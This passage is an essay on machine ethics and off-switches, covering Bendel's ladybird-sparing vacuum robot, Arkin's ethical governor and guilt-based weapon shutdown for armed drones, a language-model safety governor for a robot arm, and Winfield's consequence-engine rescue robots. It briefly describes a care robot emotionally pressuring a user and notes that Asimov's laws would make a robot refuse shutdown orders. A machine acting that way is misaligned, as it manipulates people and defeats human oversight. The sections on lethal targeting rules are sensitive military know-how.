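# Ethical codes for robots and off-switches for AI systems that act unlawfully

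## What a robot's ethical code and off-switch must do

Machine ethics is the study of how to make a machine's behaviour conform to ethical standards when nobody is steering it. Most writing on ethics and technology is instead about the people who build and use machines. Anderson and Anderson illustrate the difference in *Machine Ethics*, a collection of the field's early work, by comparing two vacuum cleaners. A person guides an ordinary one around the room, but a Roomba moves by itself, so any restraint on it has to be built in.

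Engineers have tried to supply that restraint with a code and an off-switch. The code is the set of moral or legal rules, duties or values against which software checks the machine's actions. The off-switch, in the wide sense used here, is the whole arrangement that halts the machine, from the evidence that triggers the stop to the state in which the machine ends up. Turner's list of possible basic laws for robots includes one that would make such a mechanism compulsory, whether it stops the system temporarily or permanently.

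### A vacuum cleaner that stops for ladybirds

Oliver Bendel, a machine ethicist at the School of Business FHNW in Switzerland, designed a household robot simple enough to show all the parts at once. *LADYBIRD* (Bendel, 2017) describes this robot, a vacuum cleaner that would spare the beetles an ordinary one sucks up along with the crumbs. Bendel published a first design study in 2014, and his university advertised a student project to build a prototype in January 2017, so the paper contains a plan but no measurements.

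The plan is a decision tree, a fixed sequence of questions that the program works through while the robot cleans. The program checks whether something is in the path, whether it is an animal and, if so, how large it is. A cat is too big for the nozzle to harm, but a ladybird is small enough to be hurt, so the robot stops in front of it and, if somebody is at home, alerts them so that they can carry it outside. Bendel puts numbered annotations beside the nodes to give the reasons for each choice, some of them moral and others to do with cost or safe operation.

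The code here is a single rule to spare ladybirds and similar harmless animals. The detector has three stages. A colour sensor checks for red or yellow, a pattern recogniser measures the size and spacing of the spots, and image recognition tries to identify the whole animal. The trigger, the condition or evidence that sets off a stop, is the identification of a small protected animal ahead. The means of stopping is to halt the robot in place.

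A stopped machine must also reach a safe state, a condition in which stopping reduces danger rather than adding to it. LADYBIRD can simply stand still, since a stationary vacuum cleaner on a carpet endangers nobody. A car that stops in a motorway lane has not reached a safe state. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) argue in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, a survey of the field, that stopping is never simply neutral, because a decision not to act is itself morally significant and gives up whatever good the machine would have done. Bendel considered a version of LADYBIRD that keeps moving and collects the insects in a separate container for the owner to release. It would clean without interruption, but it might injure the animals.

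The detector can make two kinds of error. A miss occurs when a real harm or violation fails to set off the trigger, as when the robot sucks up a ladybird. A false alarm occurs when the robot stops although there was no real harm or violation. Bendel's example is a piece of pizza, which can also be red with spots, and this is why he wants the image of the whole object checked last. If the program requires colour, spots and outline all to match, the robot will stop for pizza less often, but it will also run over a ladybird whose spots the camera cannot make out in the shadow of the sofa. Because ladybirds are rare on living-room floors, even a good detector can produce more false alarms than true ones. How many needless stops to accept for each ladybird saved is an ethical question that sensors cannot settle.

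Bendel's code leaves spiders, woodlice and flies unprotected, because some people buy a vacuum cleaner partly to get rid of spiders. Bendel admits that this contradicts the idea of an animal-friendly robot. But he argues that a household robot may follow the morality of its owner, who chose it for that purpose, much as shoppers choose fair-trade coffee.

### Machines built to be safe and machines that reason

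Most of the field uses the vocabulary from the philosopher James Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*. An ethical impact agent merely has effects that matter morally. Moor's example is the robot camel jockeys in Qatar, which reduce the exploitation of children. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security, like a cash machine that pays out the right amount or an aircraft system that warns of a collision. An explicit ethical agent applies general principles to many kinds of situations and resolves conflicts between them. A full ethical agent does all this with consciousness, intentionality and free will, as an adult human does. Moor thought explicit agents were the right goal, since full agents might never exist and implicit ones were "too little".

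By this standard LADYBIRD looks implicit. Bendel did the moral reasoning, and the machine contains only its result; the annotations are for the programmer and the instruction manual. But Tolmeijer and colleagues count a machine as explicit if its programming directly includes normative premises, and "spare small beetles" is surely one. Moor's *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007) concedes that the difference may sometimes be one of degree, which seems right here. The typology has lasted, and Czyszczoń (2025) reassesses its value to regulators in light of the European Union's AI Act.

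For an implicit agent, the off-switch's trigger is a list that an engineer can read and test item by item. An explicit agent works out whether something is wrong at the moment it acts, so engineers have to test its judgement in situations they may not have thought of. Moor would do this largely by asking the machine to justify its decisions and comparing its answers with those of good human decision-makers.

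### Where the code comes from

In *Artificial morality* (2005), Colin Allen, Iva Smit and Wendell Wallach divided the ways of giving a machine an ethical code into three types, and this division is still used. In a top-down approach, people write the rules or encode a theory, and the program applies them. According to Tolmeijer and colleagues, this makes the machine's behaviour predictable, but someone has to turn loosely stated human knowledge into precise instructions and may lose part of it. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, adds the harder problem that the designer must decide in advance which rules to include, so the rules may not cover a new kind of situation.

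In a bottom-up approach, the machine learns from labelled examples, from rewards, or through simulated evolution. Its designers don't have to state the rule, but they can't be sure which rule the machine has learned or whether it will hold for cases unlike the training examples. Wallach (2007), in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots*, also points out that it is unclear what goal an evolving moral agent should have.

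A hybrid approach combines the two. LADYBIRD would probably end up as one, with a handwritten rule about beetles and an image recogniser trained on photographs of them. Even if the rule is clear, the machine can break it when the recogniser mistakes a beetle for a crumb.

### Duties, consequences, virtues and law

Tolmeijer and colleagues found 49 papers describing 48 ethical machines and sorted them by the kind of ethical theory each one used. Fifteen papers relied on duties and nine on consequences, and one 2004 paper is in both groups. Twelve combined theories, and none used virtue alone. The survey predates robots run by language models, so its totals are out of date, but what each kind of code requires of a machine has not changed.

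A code of duties compares a proposed action with a set of rules. The comparison takes little computation, but the machine needs enough knowledge to recognise that a rule applies. The rules also need to be at the right level of detail. Each exception makes a rule longer, and two rules may require incompatible actions. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, distinguish hard constraints, which the machine may never violate, from soft ones, which it may stretch for the sake of other goals. Soft constraints, which philosophers call prima facie duties, suit real life better, but the designer must decide which duty takes priority and when.

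A code of consequences ranks actions by how well things turn out for everyone affected. It requires much more of the machine, which needs a model of the world good enough to predict the results of each option, a measure of how good each result is, and a point at which to stop calculating. Setting that point is difficult because an action's effects have no natural end, and Allen and colleagues suspect that this puts some ethical principles beyond effective computation. Choosing a measure is also difficult. Survivors are easy to count, but well-being is closer to what people care about, and two reasonable measures of it can lead to different choices. Even so, Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* calls consequences the practical choice for a robot and says it is much harder to see how to base one on duties or virtues. This seems at odds with the survey's fifteen-to-nine count. A likely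 explanation is that a moving robot can simulate physical results such as a collision, while much of the work on duties was software that reasons about cases already described in words or logic.

Virtue ethics evaluates character, so a good action is one that a courageous or benevolent person would do. Allen and colleagues describe the engineering task as giving a machine the right tendencies to react, a problem of "moral psychology, not moral calculation". One might train a machine to imitate a virtuous person, but somebody would have to choose the person and decide which traits count most. Virtue is also a poor basis for triggering an off-switch, which needs an event that has either happened or not. Tolmeijer and colleagues note that even a series of actions does not establish a virtue unless the reasons behind them are known.

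The remaining candidate is existing law, which can be specific enough for a program to check. Allen and colleagues' article gives two sample constraints, to obey posted speed limits and never to cause harm to a human being. A program can compare a speed limit with a speedometer reading, but the ban on harm gives it nothing to measure. Law is also public, so the owner of a stopped machine, a regulator and a judge can all check the same log against the same text, and there are already courts and penalties to enforce it. Tolmeijer and colleagues call law a "second-best solution" when they discuss how to test moral machines. A tester who uses it doesn't have to choose between popular opinion, which has approved of slavery, and expert opinion, which is divided.

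Law also falls short. Some of its central terms are vague. The laws of war forbid harm out of proportion to the military objective, but according to Nallur, no known ethical governor, a component that checks each proposed action and blocks those that break the code, could make the inference needed to assess proportionality. Programmers also have to list the exceptions to legal rules, such as emergencies or a police officer's instructions, that human drivers handle easily. And much bad conduct is lawful. Tolmeijer and colleagues observe that lying is legal in most contexts, yet people would be outraged by a machine that deceived them all the time. Anderson and Anderson describe a demonstration video in which a reminder robot for older people lectures a woman about her medication. When she has guests and sends it away, it answers, "You don't love me anymore". This seems to break no law. A trigger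 based on law alone will miss such conduct. One based on morality in general would catch some of it, but would also stop machines over conduct about which reasonable people disagree.

### Asimov's laws are not a specification

The best-known ethical code for robots comes from Isaac Asimov's fiction. Under its three laws, a robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the first two. In 1985 Asimov added a law that overrides all three and forbids harm to humanity as a whole.

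Scholars disagree about what sort of code this is. Nallur treats it as consequentialist, while van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, call it more or less deontological, or duty-based. Both readings are plausible, because the laws are written as commands but applying the first one requires predicting harm. Taken literally, the first law has strange results. Moor points out that a robot might have to roam the world preventing injuries, or that a robot assistant might block its owner's plans because nearly every plan carries some risk. The laws also make a bad off-switch because obedience ranks second, so a robot that predicts that shutting down will harm someone must refuse the order, even if its prediction is wrong.

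Asimov's laws also leave most of the engineering work undone. Wallach says that to apply them sensibly, a robot would need to know the exceptions, understand human motives, resolve conflicts between rules, and make decisions when information is poor or the effects of an action are unpredictable. Asimov supplied none of this, and his plots depend on the gaps. Wallach cites Roger Clarke, who concluded from the stories that an engineer might well give up on rules as a way of building robots that must behave morally. That goes too far for a machine with one narrow job, such as LADYBIRD, but it is fair for a robot that has to handle whatever situations arise.

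### The case against moral machines

Some philosophers think building moral machines is a mistake. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins examine the reasons machine ethicists give for doing so, including that moral machines are inevitable, will prevent harm and will be trusted by the public, and find none of them convincing. They argue that manufacturers already know how to deal with dangerous products, by putting a guard on a lawn mower or a sensor in a lift door, or by restricting where people may use the product. They would call a robot that does not hurt anyone "safe", because calling it moral encourages people to believe that it cares about them. Borrowing a phrase from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, they describe the word "moral" as a linguistic "trojan horse". They add that a machine can work in a morally charged setting without having a moral role. Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls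 for signs of a heart attack, informs the operator, who then decides what to do. They conclude that the development of commercial moral machines should stop until machine ethicists give better reasons for it.

Eight researchers reply in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), and they concede some points about moral standing. Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson write that ethical machines lack the qualities that make humans morally responsible and so are not full ethical agents. They welcome this because the blame for a machine's misconduct then stays with the people who designed and built it. Fabio Fossa shares the worry about describing machines in human terms, and Alan Winfield, who builds ethical robots as scientific experiments, is sceptical about using them in the real world.

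Whether ordinary safety engineering is enough remains in dispute. Allen and colleagues argued that it is not. A toaster that catches fire is blameless, but blamelessness of that kind in a complex machine does little to protect the people around it, and a machine meant to minimise harm has to consider possible harms when it selects an action. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply to arguments of this type that the setting can be restricted. Nobody can predict the next move of the Go program AlphaGo, and nobody needs to, because it only plays Go. This reply works for board games but is much weaker for a robot used only in homes, hospitals or streets. "Safe" also does not quite describe LADYBIRD, which stops even though no person is in danger. Bendel uses "machine morality" as others use "artificial intelligence", to compare machines with humans without claiming that the two are identical. On that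 reading, the objection about standing is much weaker.

Ryan Tonkens raises a different objection, which van Wynsberghe and Robbins also cite. He argues that programming ethics into machines is pointless because people will never agree on which ethical theory to use. Bendel replies that only the owner has to agree to a vacuum cleaner's ethical code. Anderson and Anderson would keep machines from acting autonomously wherever ethicists disagree about the right behaviour. Neither answer covers a machine that moves among strangers who never chose its code. For such a machine, the law is the closest thing to an agreed standard, despite its gaps.

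## The ethical governor: the laws of war as a robot's code

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, based his ethical code for armed robots on international law because the people a robot might shoot have no say in its code. In a three-year project that began in 2006, funded by the US Army Research Office, Arkin and his students designed software that checks each use of lethal force a robot proposes and blocks any that would break the laws of war. The project usually gets credit for the first implementation of ethical reasoning in a machine, according to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018).

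Arkin called the component an ethical governor, after the device that James Watt used to keep steam engines within safe limits. It sits between the software that plans the robot's behaviour and the hardware that carries it out. A proposed lethal action reaches the weapons only if the governor allows it. Otherwise, the governor blocks the action or replaces it with an acceptable alternative, and sends the reason to the planning software and the operator.

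### Why the laws of war

The laws of war suited a programmer because they were already written down, as were the rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops on a particular mission what they may attack and where. *Robot warriors to get a guide to ethics* (2009), a news story about the project, says the laws were chosen because they had long been codified and were clearly worded. According to the summary in Just Security's *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, Arkin's 2009 book goes further and argues that battlefield ethics is easier to build into a machine than ethics for the rest of life. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012) could use ordinary logic, in which statements about objects are true or false, because the legal texts state fairly clearly what they require and forbid. They thought a robot in health care would need deontic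 logic, which can represent obligation and permission directly.

Some evidence suggested that people would accept this code. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin 2009), the final report to the Army, describes an online survey of roboticists, policymakers, military personnel and the general public. Of those who answered, 72% agreed that ethical standards for soldiers also apply to robots. Respondents thought the laws of war applied most and unspecified "additional moral standards" least. The typical respondent was a man in his twenties or thirties who liked robots, so the survey is a poor guide to public opinion. Even in this group, 56% found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take a human life, which means many of those who thought soldiers' ethical standards apply to robots must also have objected to robots that kill.

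### From a proposed shot to a decision

The governor stores each rule as a record that contains its type (prohibition or obligation), its legal source, a description for human readers, and a logical formula. The rule that protects cultural property has the formula "TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark", so the prohibition applies when both statements are true. Prohibitions come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, but obligations come only from the rules of engagement.

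To establish which statements are true, a program called the evidence generator converts sensor readings, mission maps and outside intelligence into simple assertions, for example that the target is inside the designated kill zone or close to a medical facility. It does this afresh for every proposal. The governor then permits force only if this condition holds:

D and not (F₁ or F₂ or …) and (O₁ or O₂ or …) and P

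D means the robot has identified the target with enough certainty. Each F is a prohibition, and any true F blocks the shot. Each O is an obligation, and at least one must be true. P means the program has found a proportionate way to attack. The check runs only while commanders have authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and while there is a military need.

If D fails, the robot can manoeuvre for a better look instead of shooting. If an enemy it identified earlier has surrendered or is wounded, the robot tells friendly forces to take that person prisoner.

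Under the clause about obligations, the robot may attack a lawful target only if the mission's rules also require it to. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, insist on this because somebody wrote the obligation and somebody accepted it, which makes it easier to say who is responsible for the shot. It also means that the robot doesn't fire when no rule applies.

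Nallur sees two advantages in constraints of this kind. If a constraint holds, the robot is mathematically certain never to reach the forbidden state, and the program can report which constraint stopped it. But this certainty applies only to the assertions inside the program. If the evidence generator fails to report a hospital near the target, the robot will fire even though its logic has worked correctly.

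### Calculating proportionality

The prohibitions work as duties, but proportionality requires a calculation of consequences. Arkin and his students based that calculation on the philosopher Michael Walzer's principle of double intention, under which an attacker must try to reduce civilian deaths, not merely avoid intending them.

The program starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target. It goes through every release position from which that weapon would work, discards those that violate a prohibition, estimates the deaths and damage for each of the rest, and keeps the position with the lowest total. If that total is too high for the target's military importance, the program moves to a less effective weapon and searches again. If no weapon has an acceptable position, it blocks the attack.

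A table defines "too high" for each of five levels of military necessity. At the lowest level, an attack may go ahead only if no collateral damage is expected. Level two allows low damage, levels three and four allow medium damage, and level five allows high damage. The team made up these values for the demonstration, along with the weapons' blast radii and success rates.

Nallur's doubt that governors can assess proportionality seems justified here. The program searches well, but it leaves the weighing of civilian lives against military advantage to the people who fill in the table and assign the target a level beforehand. A commander who labels every target as level five removes most of the restraint, even though the law stays the same.

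### A funeral and a convoy

Arkin and colleagues ran the governor in MissionLab, their laboratory's simulator for robot missions. In one scenario, an unmanned aircraft finds enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery. The scenario is loosely based on a 2006 event in which the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. The planner's default is to attack any enemy it has identified, so it proposes to fire.

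The evidence generator records that the target is a group of fighters, that the robot has identified it, that it is in the kill zone, and that it is near a cultural landmark. D is therefore true. The governor checks prohibitions next. The formula about cultural landmarks is also true, because the programmers classed the cemetery as one. The governor therefore blocks the shot and reports the reason, without checking the obligation to attack enemy groups or running the proportionality search.

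The constraint produces the intended result, but it protects the cemetery, and the mourners benefit only because they are standing in it. If the same people had gathered in an open field, this constraint would not have stopped the attack, even if the robot had mistaken some civilians among them for fighters.

In another simulated mission, an enemy convoy stops between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. No prohibition rules out attacking the convoy, and the rules of engagement require it. The proportionality search rejects release positions that would damage the hospital or the apartments, and finds one from which a 500-pound bomb would spare both. The bomb would probably kill the people in the taxi, but the governor permits the attack because no available position would avoid all civilian casualties and the necessity level allows a few.

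### The override and the record of responsibility

A human can reverse the governor in either direction. Arkin and colleagues combine the governor's decision and the operator's override by an exclusive "or", which means that the override flips whatever the governor has decided:

| Governor's decision | Override | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | No | Cannot fire |
| Do not fire | Yes | Can fire |
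| Fire | No | Can fire |
| Fire | Yes | Cannot fire |

A single operator can override the governor with an emergency stop that immediately prevents the robot from firing, without giving a reason. Overriding the governor to make the robot fire takes two people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior, each with a separate code. The operator must read and tick off every constraint the shot would violate, and the system then automatically notifies higher authorities. The designers would also send a record of the override to military lawyers and international authorities. They suggest it might be wiser to leave out the override that permits firing, so that the system "can only err on the side of not firing".

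That seems the better design, because with an exclusive "or" the same signal has opposite effects depending on the governor's state. If an operator tried to veto a shot just as the governor withdrew its own permission, the veto would, by the logic alone, restore permission. The two-person rule should prevent this, but a stop command is easier to trust if it can only stop the weapon.

The record of responsibility begins before take-off. A program called the responsibility advisor checks the operator's identity and training date, then explains in plain language each obligation to use force and shows related cases from the news. The operator accepts the obligations one at a time, reviews any prohibitions that have changed since training, and types their name to take responsibility for the mission.

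Arkin and colleagues offer this as a reply to the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argues that fully autonomous weapons are unethical because nobody could justly bear responsibility for their war crimes. The advisor identifies a person who agreed to the rules, but it is less clear whether this answers Sparrow's objection, which is about the fairness of blaming someone for what an autonomous machine does. Accepting the rule about cemeteries does not mean an operator foresaw that the robot would fail to recognise one. The designers concede that it would be naive to expect their program to solve every problem of responsibility.

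### Guilt as an automatic off-switch

The ethical governor acts before the robot fires. Arkin and his student Patrick Ulam added a component called the ethical adaptor, which acts afterwards and is closer to an off-switch for unlawful conduct. It keeps a running number in a variable called guilt. In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, Arkin explains the choice of guilt by noting that psychologists credit it with producing constructive changes in behaviour. The designers do not suggest that the robot feels anything.

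After each attack, the robot estimates the actual damage from its own sensors and from reports by people on the ground. It then compares this with the governor's estimate from before the shot. If the actual harm exceeds the prediction by more than a set margin, guilt rises. Criticism from a human operator can also raise it. Leaving out two adjustment terms that make no difference in the published example, Arkin and colleagues calculate the increase as

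guilt added = a × (σ₁β₁ + σ₂β₂ + σ₃β₃ + σ₄β₄)

The βs measure friendly casualties, civilian casualties, civilian casualties beyond what the target's importance allowed, and building damage beyond what it allowed. Their weights, the σs, are infinity, 1, 50 and 25, respectively. The factor a is 1 for missions of low importance, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high.

In the simulated example, a robot helicopter on a mission of medium importance predicts no civilian harm and bombs an enemy unit. Ground forces then report two dead civilians, and the robot detects serious damage to a nearby building. Each result is one step worse than predicted, so its guilt value rises by 0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25), or 57.75. Guilt never falls during a mission. Each class of weapon has its own threshold, lower for the more destructive ones, and 57.75 is enough to disable the bombs. The helicopter attacks its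 next target with missiles and again causes civilian deaths it did not predict. Guilt reaches the maximum of 100, and every weapon shuts down.

The helicopter can keep flying as an unarmed scout, which is its safe state. Its weapons stay off until someone reviews the mission after the helicopter returns, unless an operator overrides the adaptor and accepts responsibility for doing so.

The law doesn't determine these thresholds. The designers say they assigned the weights arbitrarily, as placeholders, and that a designer or commander would set the maximum. They suggest tuning the numbers in simulation or through a learning method that did not yet exist. The factor for importance is more troubling than the placeholders because it is part of the design. The same two deaths and damaged building would add 77 points on an unimportant mission but only 38.5 on an important one. International law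 does allow more incidental harm when the military advantage is greater, but the governor already accounts for this when it decides whether to permit the attack. The adaptor accounts for it again after the harm has turned out worse than expected.

The trigger also measures the gap between predicted and observed harm, which is an imperfect sign of unlawful conduct. If the governor correctly predicts ten civilian deaths and the table allows them, the comparison adds no guilt, however many such attacks follow. Harm that nobody observes adds none either. If ground forces had not reported the two deaths in the example, the damaged building alone would have added 18.75. Because the adaptor reacts only after harm occurs, it cannot prevent the first unlawful strike.

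If the system wrongly attributes damage to the robot, such as damage from somebody else's shell, it disables weapons that nearby soldiers may be relying on. Arkin and colleagues accept this risk. Their system can only become less destructive as its predictions fail, and they argue that a robot that can disable its own weapons is better than one that can't. That position is reasonable for a weapon whose predictions have just proved wrong.

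### What the team tested

All of this ran in simulation. The governor blocked and permitted attacks as its designers intended, and the adaptor disabled weapons at the right thresholds. To test the responsibility advisor, an experimenter acted as a new user and confirmed that the right rules appeared for two missions. Later experiments would have to test whether reading those rules makes operators more law-abiding.

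Dennis and Fisher note that the scenarios gave the governor the information it needed about its targets. The simulations therefore show that the rules produce the intended answer when the inputs are correct, but not how often a governor on a real aircraft would allow an unlawful shot or block a lawful one.

In the conclusions of his 2007 technical report, which *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (2008) reprints, Arkin described the work as very preliminary and said it was too early to tell whether it would succeed. *Ethical Robots*, a Communications of the ACM news article about the project, reported that it was unclear when, if ever, the US Defense Department would use the system.

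### Can a robot tell a civilian from a fighter?

The main objection concerns D, the statement that the robot has identified its target. Many fighters wear no uniform, so a soldier has to judge from what a man with a rifle is doing, and why, whether he is an insurgent, a bodyguard or a farmer. Nallur considers it fundamentally difficult to turn the distinction between military and civilian targets into constraints. Arkin and colleagues themselves call accurate identification an assumption of their research, and in 2012 they described it as beyond the state of the art in most situations.

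How much this matters depends on who is in the area. Suppose a recogniser classifies 95% of people correctly, fighters and civilians alike. In a town with 10 fighters among 1,000 people, it would label about 10 fighters and 50 civilians as targets, so most of the attacks it prompted would be unlawful. On a battlefield with 990 fighters and 10 civilians, it would label about 940 fighters and, on average, half a civilian. The difference comes from the base rate, which here is the share of people in the area who are fighters.

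According to *Robot warriors to get a guide to ethics*, Arkin intended the governor for wars in which civilians have left the combat zone. Kinne and Stojanov, in *Grounding Drones' Ethical Use Reasoning*, question this framing of the problem as a classical war between states, given the circumstances in which most programmes for autonomous weapons began.

Arkin replies that robots should be compared with human soldiers. *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* cites a 2006 survey of troops in Iraq by the US Army Surgeon General's office. About 10% of soldiers and marines reported mistreating civilians, by hitting them or destroying their property unnecessarily, and 17% agreed that all civilians should be treated as insurgents. Arkin expects robots to behave better than this, though not perfectly.

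He gives several reasons why they might. A robot doesn't need to defend itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure. It feels no anger or fear. It can draw on more sensors and combine their readings faster than a person. It also need not ignore evidence that contradicts its expectations, as people do under stress. Arkin believes this tendency contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

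A robot's ability to hold fire is the strongest of these points. It lets a designer demand a very high level of certainty and accept many missed chances to attack, which no army could ask of soldiers whose lives are at risk. But the survey data support Arkin's case less than he suggests. They are evidence that soldiers, out of anger or contempt, mistreat people they know to be civilians, which a machine without anger may well avoid, but not that a machine can tell who is a civilian. The data also come from Iraq, where insurgents and civilians lived in the same streets, the setting the governor was least suited to. Kinne and Stojanov ask what evidence there is that machines will prove morally superior, and this work has not yet provided any. Arkin himself lists better ways of telling combatants from civilians among the "daunting problems remaining".

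### Later governors, for care and for robot arms

In 2017 Arkin and Jaeeun Shim adapted the ethical governor for people with Parkinson's disease, who often lose control of their facial muscles. A caregiver may miss or misread what a patient feels, which can harm both their relationship and the care. Dennis and Fisher describe a governor that observes patient and caregiver together. One part detects evidence such as raised voices and expresses it in logical form. A set of rules then selects a response, which may be a spoken remark or a gesture.

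The governor has the same basic architecture, but it now monitors people instead of a machine's plans and acts only when it detects a problem. It also has more time to reason than a robot that must prevent an accident. Its mistakes are milder too, since a false alarm interrupts a conversation that was going well, and a missed problem leaves the patient where they would have been without the robot.

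Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, replace the written rules with a learned judgement. Their governor supervises a robot arm. It takes a sentence describing the arm's task and passes it to DistilBERT, a small language model that they trained further on a collection of everyday actions labelled as morally acceptable or not. The model's output goes into a risk score:

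R = 0.6p + 0.2(1 − m) + 0.2v

Here p is the probability that the task is unsafe, m is the larger of the two probabilities for "safe" and "unsafe", and v is their variance. If R reaches a threshold, the arm abandons the task and moves to a preset safe pose. The weights were chosen empirically, and the paper gives no value for the threshold.

The two probabilities add up to one, so R always rises when p rises. The terms for uncertainty and variance change the value of R, but they never change which of two tasks counts as riskier, so a threshold on p alone could serve the same purpose.

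The classifier was tested on 2,782 cases, which appear to be held-out sentences from the same collection, not descriptions of robot tasks. It correctly passed 1,173 acceptable actions and correctly flagged 866 unacceptable ones, but it also raised 324 false alarms and missed 419 unacceptable actions. Its accuracy was 73%. It let through about a third of the unacceptable actions and stopped more than a fifth of the acceptable ones. During training, its error on familiar examples fell from 0.62 to below 0.05 while its error on new ones rose from about 0.55 to nearly 1.75, which is the usual sign that a model has overfitted to its training examples.

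The paper acknowledges the overfitting but calls it consistent with a conservative safety filter. However, a conservative filter would accept extra false alarms to avoid misses, and this one has more misses than false alarms. A lower threshold could correct that, but it would also stop more harmless tasks, and it would not solve the perception problem that Arkin's governor also had. This governor reads a description of the task and has no camera, so if a person steps into the arm's path, the score stays the same. The paper presents the governor as an addition to conventional safety controllers and lists vision and proximity sensing as planned improvements.

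## The Bristol robots: preventing harm by predicting consequences

Arkin's ethical governor can block harmful actions but can't start helpful ones. If somebody is about to walk into a hole, a robot that only checks its own plans for harm can stand still without breaking any rule. Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory in England, wanted a robot that would intervene. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) gave a small wheeled robot a simulation of itself and its surroundings, which it used to predict how each possible action would affect it and a person nearby. They called this mechanism a consequence engine.

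The robot's ethical code therefore ranks actions by their results. The team developed this code partly by accident. Winfield (2014) recalls in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, that the team set out to test the engine and "ended up building a minimally ethical robot". The team's rule resembles Asimov's first law because it covers harm that the robot could have prevented, but they don't suggest that an ethicist would accept it.

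### How the engine chooses an action

The engine works in a loop:

1. A tracking system supplies the positions and headings of the robot and the person.
2. The engine takes one possible action and simulates the robot carrying it out while the person keeps moving as before.
3. An evaluator gives the result two danger scores, one for the robot and one for the person. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision, and 10 means a probable fall into the hole.
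4. The engine repeats this for every other action.
5. A rule selects among the scored actions, and the engine passes the selection to the robot's controller.

Winfield and colleagues work through a case in which the robot and a person are both heading for a hole, with the person on the robot's right:

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, person falls |
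| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | Robot and person collide |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, person falls |

Under this rule, the robot first checks whether the person is equally safe whatever it does. If so, it takes an action that is safe for itself; otherwise, it takes the action with the lowest danger score for the person. Here the person's scores differ, and the lowest is 4, so the robot moves ahead and to the right and bumps into the person to keep them out of the hole. An ordinary safety rule would have forbidden the collision.

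The robot's own safety matters only when the person's score is the same for every action. If one action would destroy the robot and leave the person untouched (10 and 0), and another would spare the robot but lightly bump the person (0 and 4), the rule selects the first. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, list this as a limitation of their version of the engine. They think a robot might reasonably come too close to a person to avoid being destroyed.

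The laboratory robot considered about 30 actions, each a move to a different point near the hole or its goal. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so in half a second it could look ten seconds ahead for every action. The program replaced the table's scores with a formula that favoured points near the robot's goal. When the simulation predicted imminent danger for somebody else, the program triggered a rescue by adding a second, stronger term that favoured points near that person.

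### One person at risk, then two

The team tested the engine on e-pucks, small wheeled robots, in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres. One e-puck, A, carried the engine. Another, H, stood in for the human and drove straight towards a virtual "hole" 60 centimetres square. H could detect obstacles but not the hole. The team had programmed the hole's position into A, and overhead cameras tracked both robots. The experiment therefore tested A's choices under almost perfect perception.

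In the first trial A was alone and avoided the hole in every run. In the second, H was heading for the hole, and A left its route, cut across H's path and then went on to its goal. A saved H every time, though the paper does not give the number of runs. A came close enough for H's own collision avoidance to turn H aside without a push, whereas a real person might walk round the robot and carry on towards the hole.

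The third trial added a second stand-in, H2, which started at the same distance from the hole as H. According to Winfield's post, A saved one of them in 16 of the 33 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14. It therefore saved at least one in about 58% of runs.

A usually had time to save one of them but sometimes saved neither. The videos showed that in these failures it started towards one robot, turned towards the other almost at once, and lost the time it needed to reach either. Winfield called this dithering. The two robots were in nearly equal danger, so the engine had no stable basis for choosing between them. A succeeded when small accidents of timing and position led the engine to detect danger to one robot first, so that A set off early enough to reach it.

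The engine keeps no memory from one cycle to the next. This helps when one person is at risk, because each new simulation corrects the errors of the last, but when two people are at risk, the robot can abandon a rescue it has already begun.

Winfield and colleagues considered adding a rule for choosing between H and H2, but decided against it because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should write such a rule. A reader of Winfield's post pointed to a solution in Asimov's novel *The Robots of Dawn*, where a robot facing an exact tie picks at random and sticks to its choice. The team's reason seems sound for rules about whom to save, since favouring children over adults, for example, is a moral judgement. It is less convincing as a reason to let the robot keep switching. Under almost any ethical theory, one rescue is better than none, and picking at random and sticking to the choice would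 probably have prevented most of the 14 total failures without ranking anyone.

### What model checking proved

Test runs cover only the situations that happen to occur in them, so Dennis and colleagues turned to model checking, in which a program checks every state that a model of the system can reach for violations of a stated property. The robot's original program was unsuitable for this, so they rewrote the engine in a form that their model checker, AJPF, could search.

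The new version keeps the actions that are least harmful to humans and then, among those, the ones least harmful to the robot. If several people are at risk, it adds up their scores. The designers wanted this to minimise the number of people harmed, but it also means that, with the scores from the table, three people bumped at low speed (a total of 12) would count as worse than one person in the hole (10).

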